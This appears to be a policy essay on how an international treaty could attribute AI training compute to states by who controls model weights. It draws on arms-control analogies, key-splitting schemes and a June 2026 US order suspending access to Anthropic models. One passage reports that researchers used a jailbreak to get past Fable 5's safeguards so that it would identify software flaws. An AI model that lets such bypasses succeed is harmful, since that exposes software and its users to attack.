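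Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies hide work that makes AI more capable. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want companies to be able to do safety research and serve customers.

A treaty with two ledgers could be just as inclusive in the first one, counting experiments, failures and data generation against the global cap. Mistakes about which model an experiment belonged to would then affect only how the total is divided between states. The same kind of job log would work for both ledgers, and companies may soon have to keep one anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things for the public, including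 how compute is allocated.

### What control of the weights is worth

A state that controls a set of weights still needs chips to run the model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* puts an average query to a large model at about 8 × 10^14 FLOP and OpenAI's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day. That comes to roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, nearly five times the compute of the run in the example. With a thousandth of that computing power, a state could answer 2.5 million prompts a day. That would probably be plenty for D's defence ministry and intelligence service but far too little for its whole economy.

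Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. More chips can run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. If that is right, the two countries would be far from equal even with identical weights. A training quota can limit how good a state's best model is, but under any attribution rule it does little to limit how much work the state gets out of that model.

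The controller isn't always the only beneficiary either. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Some of the capability from A's run could therefore reach states that have no agreement with A. Charging those states would require proof of what they took, and A could have protected its model better. Both are reasons to leave the charge with A.

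Newer methods also reduce the value of old weights. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, D could match the 1.5-unit model a year later with its own 0.5 units. This supports charging for a run once, in the year it happens, rather than for as long as somebody keeps the weights.

With these qualifications, step 3 seems sound. Partners who can only query the model also benefit from it, but A can cut off their access, and nobody can cut off A's.

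Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 does not follow from them, because quotas could instead charge whoever can save compute most easily, which was the case for charging the operator. But in a large project, the party that will control the model usually decides how ambitious it should be and whether it is worth building. Charging that party makes it weigh the model's value against the quota it uses. Charging by control also gives governments a motive to write contracts under which nobody in particular seems to control the weights, so the rule needs a definition of control that does not depend on how contracts are worded.

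### Carbon accounts

Climate policy offers a similar choice. A government's official emissions inventory covers what factories, cars and power stations emit on its territory. Economists also calculate consumption accounts, which assign the emissions from making exported steel to the country that uses it. The location rule resembles the territorial inventory, while the control rule is closer to the consumption account because it assigns training compute to whoever controls the resulting weights.

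Consumption accounts have the advantage of including production that has moved to a country with weaker rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes this movement, called carbon leakage, as a reason many emissions trading systems give companies free allowances. Training could move in the same way if some states stayed outside the treaty. If A rented a data centre in one of them, a location rule would charge nobody. A control rule could charge A once A held the weights, provided inspectors could establish how much compute had gone into them.

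For carbon, such accounts require a great deal of estimation, because goods and their components pass through many countries. A training run should require less, because it has one main product and, if the operator keeps proper records, one log. The comparison with carbon, like the one with fish, fails when several states receive copies of the weights, so the treaty needs a separate rule for dividing the charge.

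Carbon accounts and training quotas also differ in purpose, which favours the control rule. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever uses the steel, and the argument for consumption accounts is mostly about fairness. If training quotas exist to limit what each state can do with AI, who receives the weights is a central question.

### Two ceilings for tanks

A treaty can count by both control and territory. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on tanks and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the parties drew up the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which would have given each state a national ceiling for its own weapons anywhere in the area. A territorial ceiling would also have limited the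 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on each state's soil, including those of foreign armies.

Under the adapted CFE Treaty, an American tank stationed in Germany would have counted against both the US national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. Lachowski (2002), in *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States*, gives Germany's national ceiling as 3,444 tanks and its territorial ceiling as 4,704, which left room for 1,260 foreign tanks even if the German army had its full number.

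Nineteen states set their two ceilings for ground weapons at the same level, so they could host foreign weapons only by giving up some of their own allowance. Russia liked this because it made stationing ground forces in new member states near the Russian border harder for NATO. A rule that counted compute by location would put every host in the position of those nineteen states. With two separate limits, the parties could decide how much foreign training each host may take in without giving up any of its own allowance.

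The treaty also exempted weapons used exclusively for research and development. This is presumably a small gap for tanks, since armies have few prototypes, but a compute treaty that copied it would exempt most of what AI developers do. Another provision allowed a state to raise its national ceiling if others lowered theirs by the same amount. No state could raise its ceiling for tanks by more than 150 in five years unless every party consented, and the limit was lower for states whose ceiling was below 750. A similar restriction would let states trade some training quota without allowing one of them to buy up the rest.

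The adapted treaty never entered into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, and Ukraine did not deposit its ratification. The NATO states waited for Russia to reduce its forces in the North Caucasus to the agreed level and to keep its promises about withdrawing from Georgia and Moldova. Russia left the original treaty on 7 November 2023. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, Sullivan (2023) announced that the United States would suspend its obligations a month after Russia's withdrawal.

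The system of two ceilings was written in detailed legal language but never operated. Its failure doesn't show that double counting is unworkable, although the quarrel was partly about a territorial limit. By its own figures, Russia had 3,534 armoured vehicles in its border regions in October 1999, during the war in Chechnya, against a new limit of 2,140. It was back under the limit by the end of 2001, but the NATO states still did not ratify.

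### A combined rule for compute

A combined rule for compute could have three parts. First, all training and research compute would count once against the global cap, with a limit on any single run. Second, compute would count against the national quota of whoever controls the resulting weights, except that research not tied to a model would count against the operator's quota or the reserve. Third, a territorial ceiling would limit how much compute each host country may have.

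To see how the national charges would work, suppose the 1.5 units have to cover a whole project. The final run takes 0.3 units, tests to prepare for it take 0.5, and general experiments take 0.7. A's team does the work on chips in H, and B receives the only copy of the weights.

| Rule | H | A | B | Charged to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
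| Final run only, to the controller | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Combined | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the combined rule, the compute for the model B receives counts against B's quota, and the compute for the experiments A's researchers learn from counts against A's. Both stay within their quotas. A would like to describe more of its experiments as preparation for B's model, and B would object, so each has a reason to check the other's figures. That safeguard fails if they cooperate. When A is short of quota and B has some to spare, both gain from describing all of A's experiments as preparation.

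The treaty could therefore charge all research to the operator unless, before the work began, the parties had registered a contract naming the model and the state that would control it. NAFO's secretariat similarly checks a fishing charter before it takes effect. The parties could still register a false contract, but they would have to commit to it before they knew how much quota each would have left at the end of the year.

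The territorial ceiling would probably work better as a limit on chips than on operations. The 1999 agreement counted tanks because a state could use them on any day it chose, and chips are similar. If the treaty collapsed, H would have all the facility's chips on its territory, even if the accounts showed that A and B had used them. H's ceiling could include an extra allowance for the shared facility, as Germany's did for allied tanks, and the other parties could decide how large a concentration of chips they would accept in one country.

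If such a ceiling were tight, it would restrict ordinary AI services in H, because the same chips also run models for customers. A state whose main advantage is its stock of chips, as Parrack argues is true of the United States, would also be reluctant to accept a low ceiling.

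## Deciding who controls a set of weights

Different parties can hold the powers to use a model's weights, share them and lock them away. For example, an American company may own a model whose encrypted weights are stored on a government's server in Asia, where officials can use the model but can't copy it. Before a treaty can attribute a training run's compute to the party that controls the weights, its drafters have to decide which powers count as control.

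### What control can mean

People use the word "control" for at least seven powers over a model. A party can hold the weight files, hold the keys that decrypt them, or own the legal rights to the model. It may be able to run the model on hardware of its choice, copy or change it, or shut it off. A government can also have legal authority over the people and companies that do any of these things.

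The power to shut a model off is a poor guide to who controls its weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Iran could disable the buildings, but that did not let it use any model inside them. Legal ownership isn't a much better guide, because a court order is of little use against a foreign government that already has the files.

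A draft American statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combines two of the powers by defining "material control" as having both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify an AI system. The definition is meant for lawsuits over harm, where it seems fair to blame only people who could have acted and were entitled to. Under a quota, it would reward broken promises, because if B holds a plain copy of the weights and has promised never to run it, B has the ability but not the authority, and so would not have material control.

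Legal authority is harder to deal with. Brookings points out that host governments may be able to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A company's home government has similar powers. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, effectively admitting that the United States could issue one.

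A reasonable compromise is to attribute to a state whatever the companies and officials under its authority can already do with the files and keys they have. B's national laboratory, for example, can copy an unencrypted file overnight without anyone abroad noticing, while H would have to send police into a building full of foreign engineers, who might wipe the keys first. If authority over the building were enough, H would control every model in the pooled facility, and the control rule would be the same as the location rule. If authority never counted, a government could leave the weights with a national company and claim not to control them.

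### Four arrangements

Case (a) is an unencrypted copy on a state's own servers. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the United States offer models with published weights to countries that would give up some performance for more local control. A licence may forbid the state to change such a model or pass it on, but the developer has no technical means of preventing either.

Case (b) is a sealed copy abroad, and Google already sells one. Google Cloud's documentation describes a version of its Gemini models for customers who want to keep their data on site. The customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, in the exact configuration Google has certified, and a Google technician installs the software. The model runs inside a "confidential virtual machine", a protected area of the computer that even the server's owner should not be able to read. Google continually checks over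 the internet that nobody has tampered with the software. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. The supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is well behind Google's best model.

NVIDIA has published a general design for products of this kind. The model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service releases the key only after checking that the hardware and software are unaltered. The customer decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and what the logs record. The developer does not see the questions or answers but keeps "exclusive control of model weights and source code".

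Some governments already accept such terms. According to SC Media, three Singaporean government agencies were among the early users of Gemini on their own premises. Buyers should still check what their encryption keys give them access to. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that lets customers keep their own keys, but those keys protect the customer's data and give no access to a model's weights.

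Case (c) comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan by the research nonprofit Forethought. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that the plan considers essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them.

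Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. To stop the United States from taking over the data centres, Forethought wants the leaders of all the founding members to have access to kill switches. It also proposes, if technically feasible, to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six out of nine) agree.

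Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. In his method, the key is the value of a polynomial at zero. For a threshold of six, the polynomial has degree five, and each founder receives one point on its curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely. The key becomes vulnerable when six founders agree, because somebody has to combine their points on a machine, and anyone who can read that machine's memory has the key from then on. The founders could reduce this risk by sending their points only to a sealed machine like the one in Nvidia's design.

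In case (d), a contract transfers ownership of the model to somebody else. New York's RAISE bill, a 2025 proposal on the safety of the largest models, originally covered this case. Under the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, a buyer became the responsible developer if it acquired the full intellectual property rights to a model, including the right to resell it, and the seller kept none of those rights.

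The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, dropped the clause. It replaced the whole article with one that defines a developer as California's SB 53 does, by who did the training. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027. Large developers must still file a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, so the state will learn of a sale even though the buyer no longer automatically takes over the seller's duties.

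The old clause would have worked badly for quotas anyway, because it covered rights but not copies. In the example, A could sell B all its rights to the model and keep a backup, and all the compute would count against B's quota. The buyer also became the developer only if the seller gave up every right, so a seller who kept one minor right remained the developer.

| Power | (a) Plain files on a state's servers | (b) Sealed copy abroad | (c) Intelsat-style project | (d) Sale by contract |
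|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the files | The state | Customer, encrypted | Founders, in encrypted parts | Buyer on delivery; seller if it keeps a copy |
| Holds the keys | No key needed | Developer | Any six founders together | Whoever has a usable copy |
| Owns the rights | Usually the developer | Developer | The project | Buyer |
| Can run it on hardware of its choice | The state | Developer | Any six founders together | Whoever has a usable copy |
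| Can copy or change it | The state | Developer | Any six founders together | Whoever has a usable copy |
| Can shut it off | The state | Developer or customer | Apparently every founder | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Has legal authority | The state | Developer's government; customer's government over the server | Governments of the host states and the contractor | Governments of buyer and seller |

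### American bombs in Europe

Governments have argued about a similar division of powers for more than fifty years. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), the United States began deploying nuclear bombs in Europe in 1954. Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons" to anyone, directly or indirectly, and Article II forbids other states to receive either. The treaty does not define "transfer" or "control".

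Under nuclear sharing, a nuclear-weapon state can station weapons in another country, include that country in decisions, train its forces to use the weapons, or let them do so (Hood, 2026). Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* explains that many states regard stationing and training as a transfer, and a part in the decisions as a form of control. The NATO states answer that a transfer occurs only when the weapons are in another state and control over them has also passed.

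The drafting history supports NATO's position. Alberque (2017), who headed an arms control section at NATO but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that American and Soviet negotiators worded the treaty together so that the alliance's arrangements could continue. NATO's collection of the negotiating papers includes the American draft of August 1965, which would have banned any increase in the number of states with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". An American amendment of March 1966 defined control as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon state. The negotiators left this definition out of the final text, which may be one reason the argument has lasted so long.

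With small changes, that definition would suit a compute quota. A state would control weights if it could run or copy them without depending on anyone else's decision. By this standard, Germany doesn't control the American bombs on its territory, and the customer with a sealed Gemini server doesn't control Gemini. The definition should omit the word "right", because otherwise a state could count as controlling a model that it owns but can't reach.

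A declassified American memo in the National Security Archive shows how far such arguments can stretch. Allied forces transported American weapons and attached them to missiles and aircraft, "although under our control". The Joint Staff had nevertheless cleared a statement denying that they did so, on the theory that a weapon nobody had yet keyed to fire was just "a very expensive chunk of iron filled with uranium". The memo's author doubted that anyone could defend this politically.

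The Joint Staff's theory is more convincing for weights, since an encrypted file is useless without its key. But American officials told their allies that nuclear sharing involved no transfer unless they decided to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. A and B could make a similar arrangement, in which B stores the encrypted weights on its servers and A promises to send the key in a crisis, which would take seconds. A compute treaty should therefore treat delivery of the key as delivery of the weights. A couldn't reverse the delivery later, because B could already have copied the weights.

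### Common ownership under Euratom

The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created a European nuclear community, separates ownership from use. Article 86 makes special fissile materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives member states, people and companies an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of the materials that have properly come into their possession, subject to duties such as safety rules and inspections. An electricity company can therefore use up Community-owned fuel without asking the other member states' permission each time.

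If compute charges followed ownership, states would quickly copy this arrangement. The members of the pooled facility could declare every model the facility's property, take plain copies home under an unlimited right of use, and charge all the training to the facility reserve. Each member would then have the full model without using any of its national quota.

Common ownership could still be useful for other purposes, such as providing a legal ground for stopping a member from selling copies to outsiders. But it might not extend to the most sensitive models. Article 86 applies only to materials subject to Euratom's safeguards, and Article 84 exempts materials set aside for defence, so the Community doesn't own the plutonium in French warheads. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI. Attributing compute by who can use the weights would cover those models too, whoever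 owned them.

### A test for control

The test for control should leave out the power to withhold a model, which has counted as control up to this point. Including it causes no trouble when there is one holder, but in a joint project every member with a veto can withhold the model, so the treaty would have to attribute the compute to all of them. The test can also leave out the power to change a model, because anyone with a usable copy can change it, and a customer who adjusts a model through the developer's service still depends on the developer.

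A state could be treated as controlling a set of weights if it, or anyone under its authority, can run the model on hardware of its choice or make a usable copy without another party's consent and before that party could prevent it. If only one state meets this test, the training run counts against its quota. If none does, the run counts against the facility reserve. If several do, a separate rule divides the compute among their quotas.

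Suppose A's team trains the 1.5-unit model and B receives the only plain copy, as in case (a). B is charged the full 1.5 units. Its quota is 1 unit, so it would have to obtain another 0.5 or do without the copy. If A also keeps a copy, both states control the weights and share the charge.

Suppose instead that a company from A places the model on a sealed server in D, as in case (b). All the training compute is attributed to A. D can use the model for as long as the company allows it. D's police could seize the server, but they would get only encrypted files, and with Google's present settings the model would stop running after half an hour without a connection.

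A server with no network connection is harder to classify. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a second version of Google's product, which runs fully disconnected on hardware that Google supplies. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated such systems are and whether the supplier could still switch them off. If the supplier couldn't, D could run the model for years without further consent, although only on that machine. One such server would matter little, but ten thousand would give D most of the benefits of a copy. The treaty could require keys that expire, so that D needs a new one from A every month, and treat any sealed machine without such a limit as a delivered copy.

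In case (c), the run would take 1.5 of the reserve's 2 units, as long as no government can decrypt the weights alone. In case (d), the contract alone would not move the charge. If A sells its rights but the files stay on its servers, the charge stays with A. The whole charge moves to B only if B has a copy and A has deleted all of its own copies, and deletion is hard to prove.

### Vetoes and dominant members

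Suppose releasing the keys requires q of T votes, and a state has w votes. The state can release the keys alone if w is at least q, and it can block everyone else from releasing them if w is greater than T − q. The test attributes the compute to a state if it can release the keys alone, and ignores its ability to block.

If the votes in the pooled facility follow the payments assumed earlier, H has 40, A 30, B 20 and D 10. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, only H can block them alone. If they need the 75% majority that the EU's gigafactory regulation requires, A can too. No state can act alone under either rule, so the charge goes to the reserve. This seems right, because H's veto doesn't let it use the model. H could still benefit from the veto, for instance by refusing to release the keys until the others gave it more machine time.

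H and A could exploit this rule by splitting a key, shutting out B and D, and charging the run to the reserve because neither can decrypt the model alone. The treaty should open the reserve only to models that every member of the facility may use on agreed terms. For any other model, the states that can decrypt it together should split the charge, which would be 0.75 units each in this case.

A member with more than half the votes controls whatever a simple majority can decide, but the original Intelsat limited this power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after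 60 days. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

Forethought's plan for AI likewise leaves most decisions to a simple majority of votes, which the United States holds on its own. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. One part of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty in its appendix does not.

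Without that second condition, the result could depend on how the project counts votes. Later members may buy 23% of the equity, and companies that buy some of it receive no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so it could release the weights alone, and the test would attribute all of the run's compute to it. If the project counted all 100 shares, the United States would need another 14.7%, which is nearly everything the other eight founders hold.

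The split key would be a firmer check than the votes. Decrypting the weights takes six founders, one more than the Five Eyes countries have, and the other four founders can block it if they stay together. If all parts of the key count equally, six of America's partners could decrypt the weights against its wishes, even though the United States could outvote them on the board. An American government would probably demand a veto over decryption as well. The charge would still stay with the reserve, because the United States couldn't decrypt the weights alone.

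These safeguards could be pointless if the company that trains the model can copy the weights first. Forethought proposes hiring one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Ordinary training uses unencrypted weights. If the contractor's engineers can read them, an American company may have a copy before anyone splits the key, and the United States would then meet the test for control. To prevent this, the project would have to train the model inside sealed hardware from the start.

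Even with perfect security, the test changes abruptly at the voting threshold. Under a two-thirds rule, a state with 66% of the votes needed to release the keys has none of the compute counted against its quota, while a state with 67% has all of it counted, so large states would try to stay just below the line. A treaty could avoid this by dividing the compute among members' quotas according to voting power. One common measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which a given member turns it from losing to winning. In the pooled facility with a two-thirds rule, H does this in 14 of the 24 orders, A in 6, and B and D in 2 each. H's quota would be charged 0.875 units, A's 0.375, and B's and D's 0.125 each. B and D are charged the same amount, although B has twice as many votes, because H needs both of them if A refuses.

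If a treaty has a facility reserve, the simpler test seems better than charging by voting power. Charging by voting power would make B and D spend quota on a model that neither could take home, and it would let governments change the charges at any time by rewriting the voting rules. It might suit a treaty without a facility reserve.

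## Weights kept at the facility with access only

If no state can copy a model or run it alone, the training counts against the facility reserve. Members can still query the model through the facility, much as customers use a commercial model through an app. This suits small states, which keep their quotas for other training, but it also leaves them dependent on whoever has authority over the facility. In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly a government can end that kind of access.

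### From the training job to the query

Suppose A's team wants to train the 1.5-unit model. It sends the facility its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. If the facility's board accepts the job, it books 1.5 of the reserve's 2 units. The model trains on sealed hardware, so A's engineers can follow its progress and read the test results but can't get at the weights. Afterwards the facility replaces the estimate with the metered figure, because faults and restarts can make a run larger than planned. A run that fails halfway still uses 0.75 units. If the run succeeds, the reserve has 0.5 units left for the year.

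Members then send queries and get answers back. They can also send data for fine-tuning. The facility does the extra training and keeps the new version in its own storage. Fine-tuning takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a model trained efficiently with 1.5 units would have roughly a trillion weights. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of D's government documents would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.00006 units. The remaining 0.5 units would cover some eight thousand such jobs, but not a second large model.

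Answering queries uses none of the reserve, because a cap on training compute doesn't count inference. It does use machine time, but the facility in this example has plenty. A centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 31 units of compute a year, and the reserve allows only 2 of those for training. At the 8 × 10^14 FLOP per query given in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, the other 29 would be enough for about ten billion queries a day. Chips run less efficiently when answering queries than when training, but even at a quarter of that rate the facility could handle 2.5 billion a day, about as many as OpenAI does.

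If members got machine time in proportion to their payments, as in the EU's gigafactories, D's tenth would be 250 million queries a day. The facility would still have to ration machine time at busy hours, and AI agents that work on one task for hours use far more of it than a chat. Members could trade their hours among themselves. None of this affects the quotas, so the treaty could leave these arrangements to the facility.

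### Competition for the reserve

The reserve is much scarcer than machine time. A member that sponsors a run pays money for it but gives up none of its quota, so each member will ask for more than it would if the run counted against its quota. If each of the four members wanted a 1.5-unit model of its own design, they would ask for 6 units in total, but the facility has only 2.

The voting rule largely determines who decides how the reserve is divided. With votes of 40, 30, 20 and 10, a two-thirds majority lets H and A divide it between themselves without anyone else's support. Under a 75% rule, they also need either B or D. That gives the small members some influence, though H and A can deal with whichever of them asks for less.

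The founders could instead give each member a fixed share of the reserve. If shares were proportional to payments, H would have 0.8 units, A 0.6, B 0.4 and D 0.2, and no member could train the 1.5-unit model without partners. This would protect B and D, but if members could use their shares for private models, the reserve would just be a second set of national quotas.

Deducting a small part of the sponsor's quota would also reduce the demand. For example, a member whose proposal the board accepts could give up a tenth of its quota, which is 0.2 units for A and 0.05 for D, and the reserve would cover the rest of the run. A would then be less likely to propose a model it doesn't much need. Deducting a fixed share of the run's compute would be simpler, but a fifth of a 1.5-unit run is 0.3 units, more than half of D's quota.

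The reserve also affects states outside the facility, because it comes out of the global cap. If the parties abolished the reserve and shared out its 2 units in proportion to the quotas, every quota would grow by a quarter, and the outside states would gain 0.375 units in total. They would probably accept a reserve only if they could join the facility later or buy access to its models.

A rival of A might also complain that A can still train with its full 2 units at home, and so end the year using models that took 3.5 units to train. This is the same result that made the location rule unattractive. But here the size of the reserve limits how much training all the members together can add this way, and A can lose its access to the shared model. How much that possible loss of access matters depends on how easily somebody can cut A off.

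Hosting now uses none of H's quota, so H keeps all 3 units and gains the jobs, the tax revenue and a say in what happens on its territory. Several states might compete to host, so the other members should ask for guarantees before construction begins, when they would be in a strong position.

### When access becomes control

A member could formally leave the weights at the facility and still get most of the benefits of a copy. The most obvious way is to have a right to demand the files. The member could then make a usable copy before the others could prevent it, so the run should count against its quota from the day the right begins. The member would prefer that the run count only when it uses the right, but then it could wait for a year in which it had quota to spare, or for a crisis in which it no longer cared about quotas.

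A might gain the same power without a contract, through the engineers it has seconded to the facility. If they administer the storage system and can read the keys, they can copy the weights for their government. The facility could require two people from different states to take part in every such operation, and keep a record that all members can read.

A model is harder to classify when only one member may use it. Suppose the facility holds the keys and member A can't copy the weights, but only A may send queries. A doesn't meet the test for control, since the facility could refuse to serve it. But the other members can't use a model that took up most of their common reserve. The run should count against A's quota, because the reserve is open only to models that every member may use.

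To enforce this, it seems better to ask whether B or D could open an account tomorrow with the same prices and limits than to count queries, because B and D could send a few thousand a month as a favour to A. The date access starts also matters. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, anyone could match the model with about 0.55 units eleven months after the run, so a member that had the model to itself until then would have had most of its value. A head start of a few weeks for testing would do little harm.

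A milder rule should apply to private fine-tuned versions. D's intelligence service may want a version trained on secret documents, which it could hardly share with the other members. Only the 0.00006 units of extra training should count against D's quota, not the full 1.5 units, because the others can still use the original model. Likewise, if A added 0.4 units of reinforcement learning and kept the result to itself, those 0.4 units should count against A's quota, even though the files stay at the facility. A would then try to get as much as possible of what it wants into the shared run, for instance by proposing training data that only its own agencies need. The other members would have to check for this when they vote on the job.

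Members could also train their own models on the outputs of the facility's model, a method called distillation. Rules about who may hold the weights would not prevent this.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing security flaws.

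At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

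The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the government was withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Five days later, the G7 leaders met in France. The National reported that the Europeans wanted the United States to give them access to the latest models as "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that safe use of the best models was in both sides' interest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, broader access would have let the G7 countries build stronger defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*,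 an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the meeting produced nothing definite.

American users got Mythos 5 back first. In a 26 June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

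Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing it by 10 September, after negotiations described in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Lutnick also kept the option of restoring the controls. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's final letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

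### Is access an export?

The department's legal power to issue the order is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred.

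The order cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but says that nobody had ever used the provision against every foreigner in the world. A defender of the order might argue that a model that writes working attack code sends dangerous technology abroad in its answers. That would justify controls on some answers, which is Mayer Brown's narrower reading of the order, but hardly on all use.

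Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was still awaiting a Senate vote when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared at the end of July. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting American chips, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says it could also affect how the bureau treats remote access to AI models.

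Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and asked the judge to cancel the order (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

In November the bureau restricted remote computing by controlling the chips, so it doesn't have to show that renting them out is an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips, wherever they are. It applies if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and data centres that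 already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also abolished the separate export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

A pooled facility could come under this rule even if the United States were not involved, because its chips would probably be American-designed. If China were one of the four members, the facility would need an American licence to serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

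### Who should bear the charge after such an order

The June events support the control rule where users are concerned. A government with its own copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it, while everyone who relied on access lost the model the same evening. It would be odd to attribute 1.5 units to D because it has an account that another government can close.

The American government's position is less clear. It had neither the files nor the keys, and at first it only stopped other people from using the models. That would not have counted as control, because the test leaves out the power to withhold a model. But from 26 June the government decided who could use Mythos 5, and it gave American organisations access first. A government that can shut others out while its own agencies keep using a model has most of what a private copy would give it.

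If the managers have to obey H's laws, H could do the same to the pooled facility by ordering them to stop serving A, B and D but continue serving H. The accounts would still show 1.5 units against the common reserve, although only H had the model. This is a good reason to count a run against the host's quota whenever the host could keep the benefits for itself. All 1.5 units would then count against H's quota, as under the location rule. If H can only switch the model off for everybody, including its own users, the units can still count against the reserve.

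Under such a rule, H would save half its quota if it limited its own authority through a credible guarantee to the other members.

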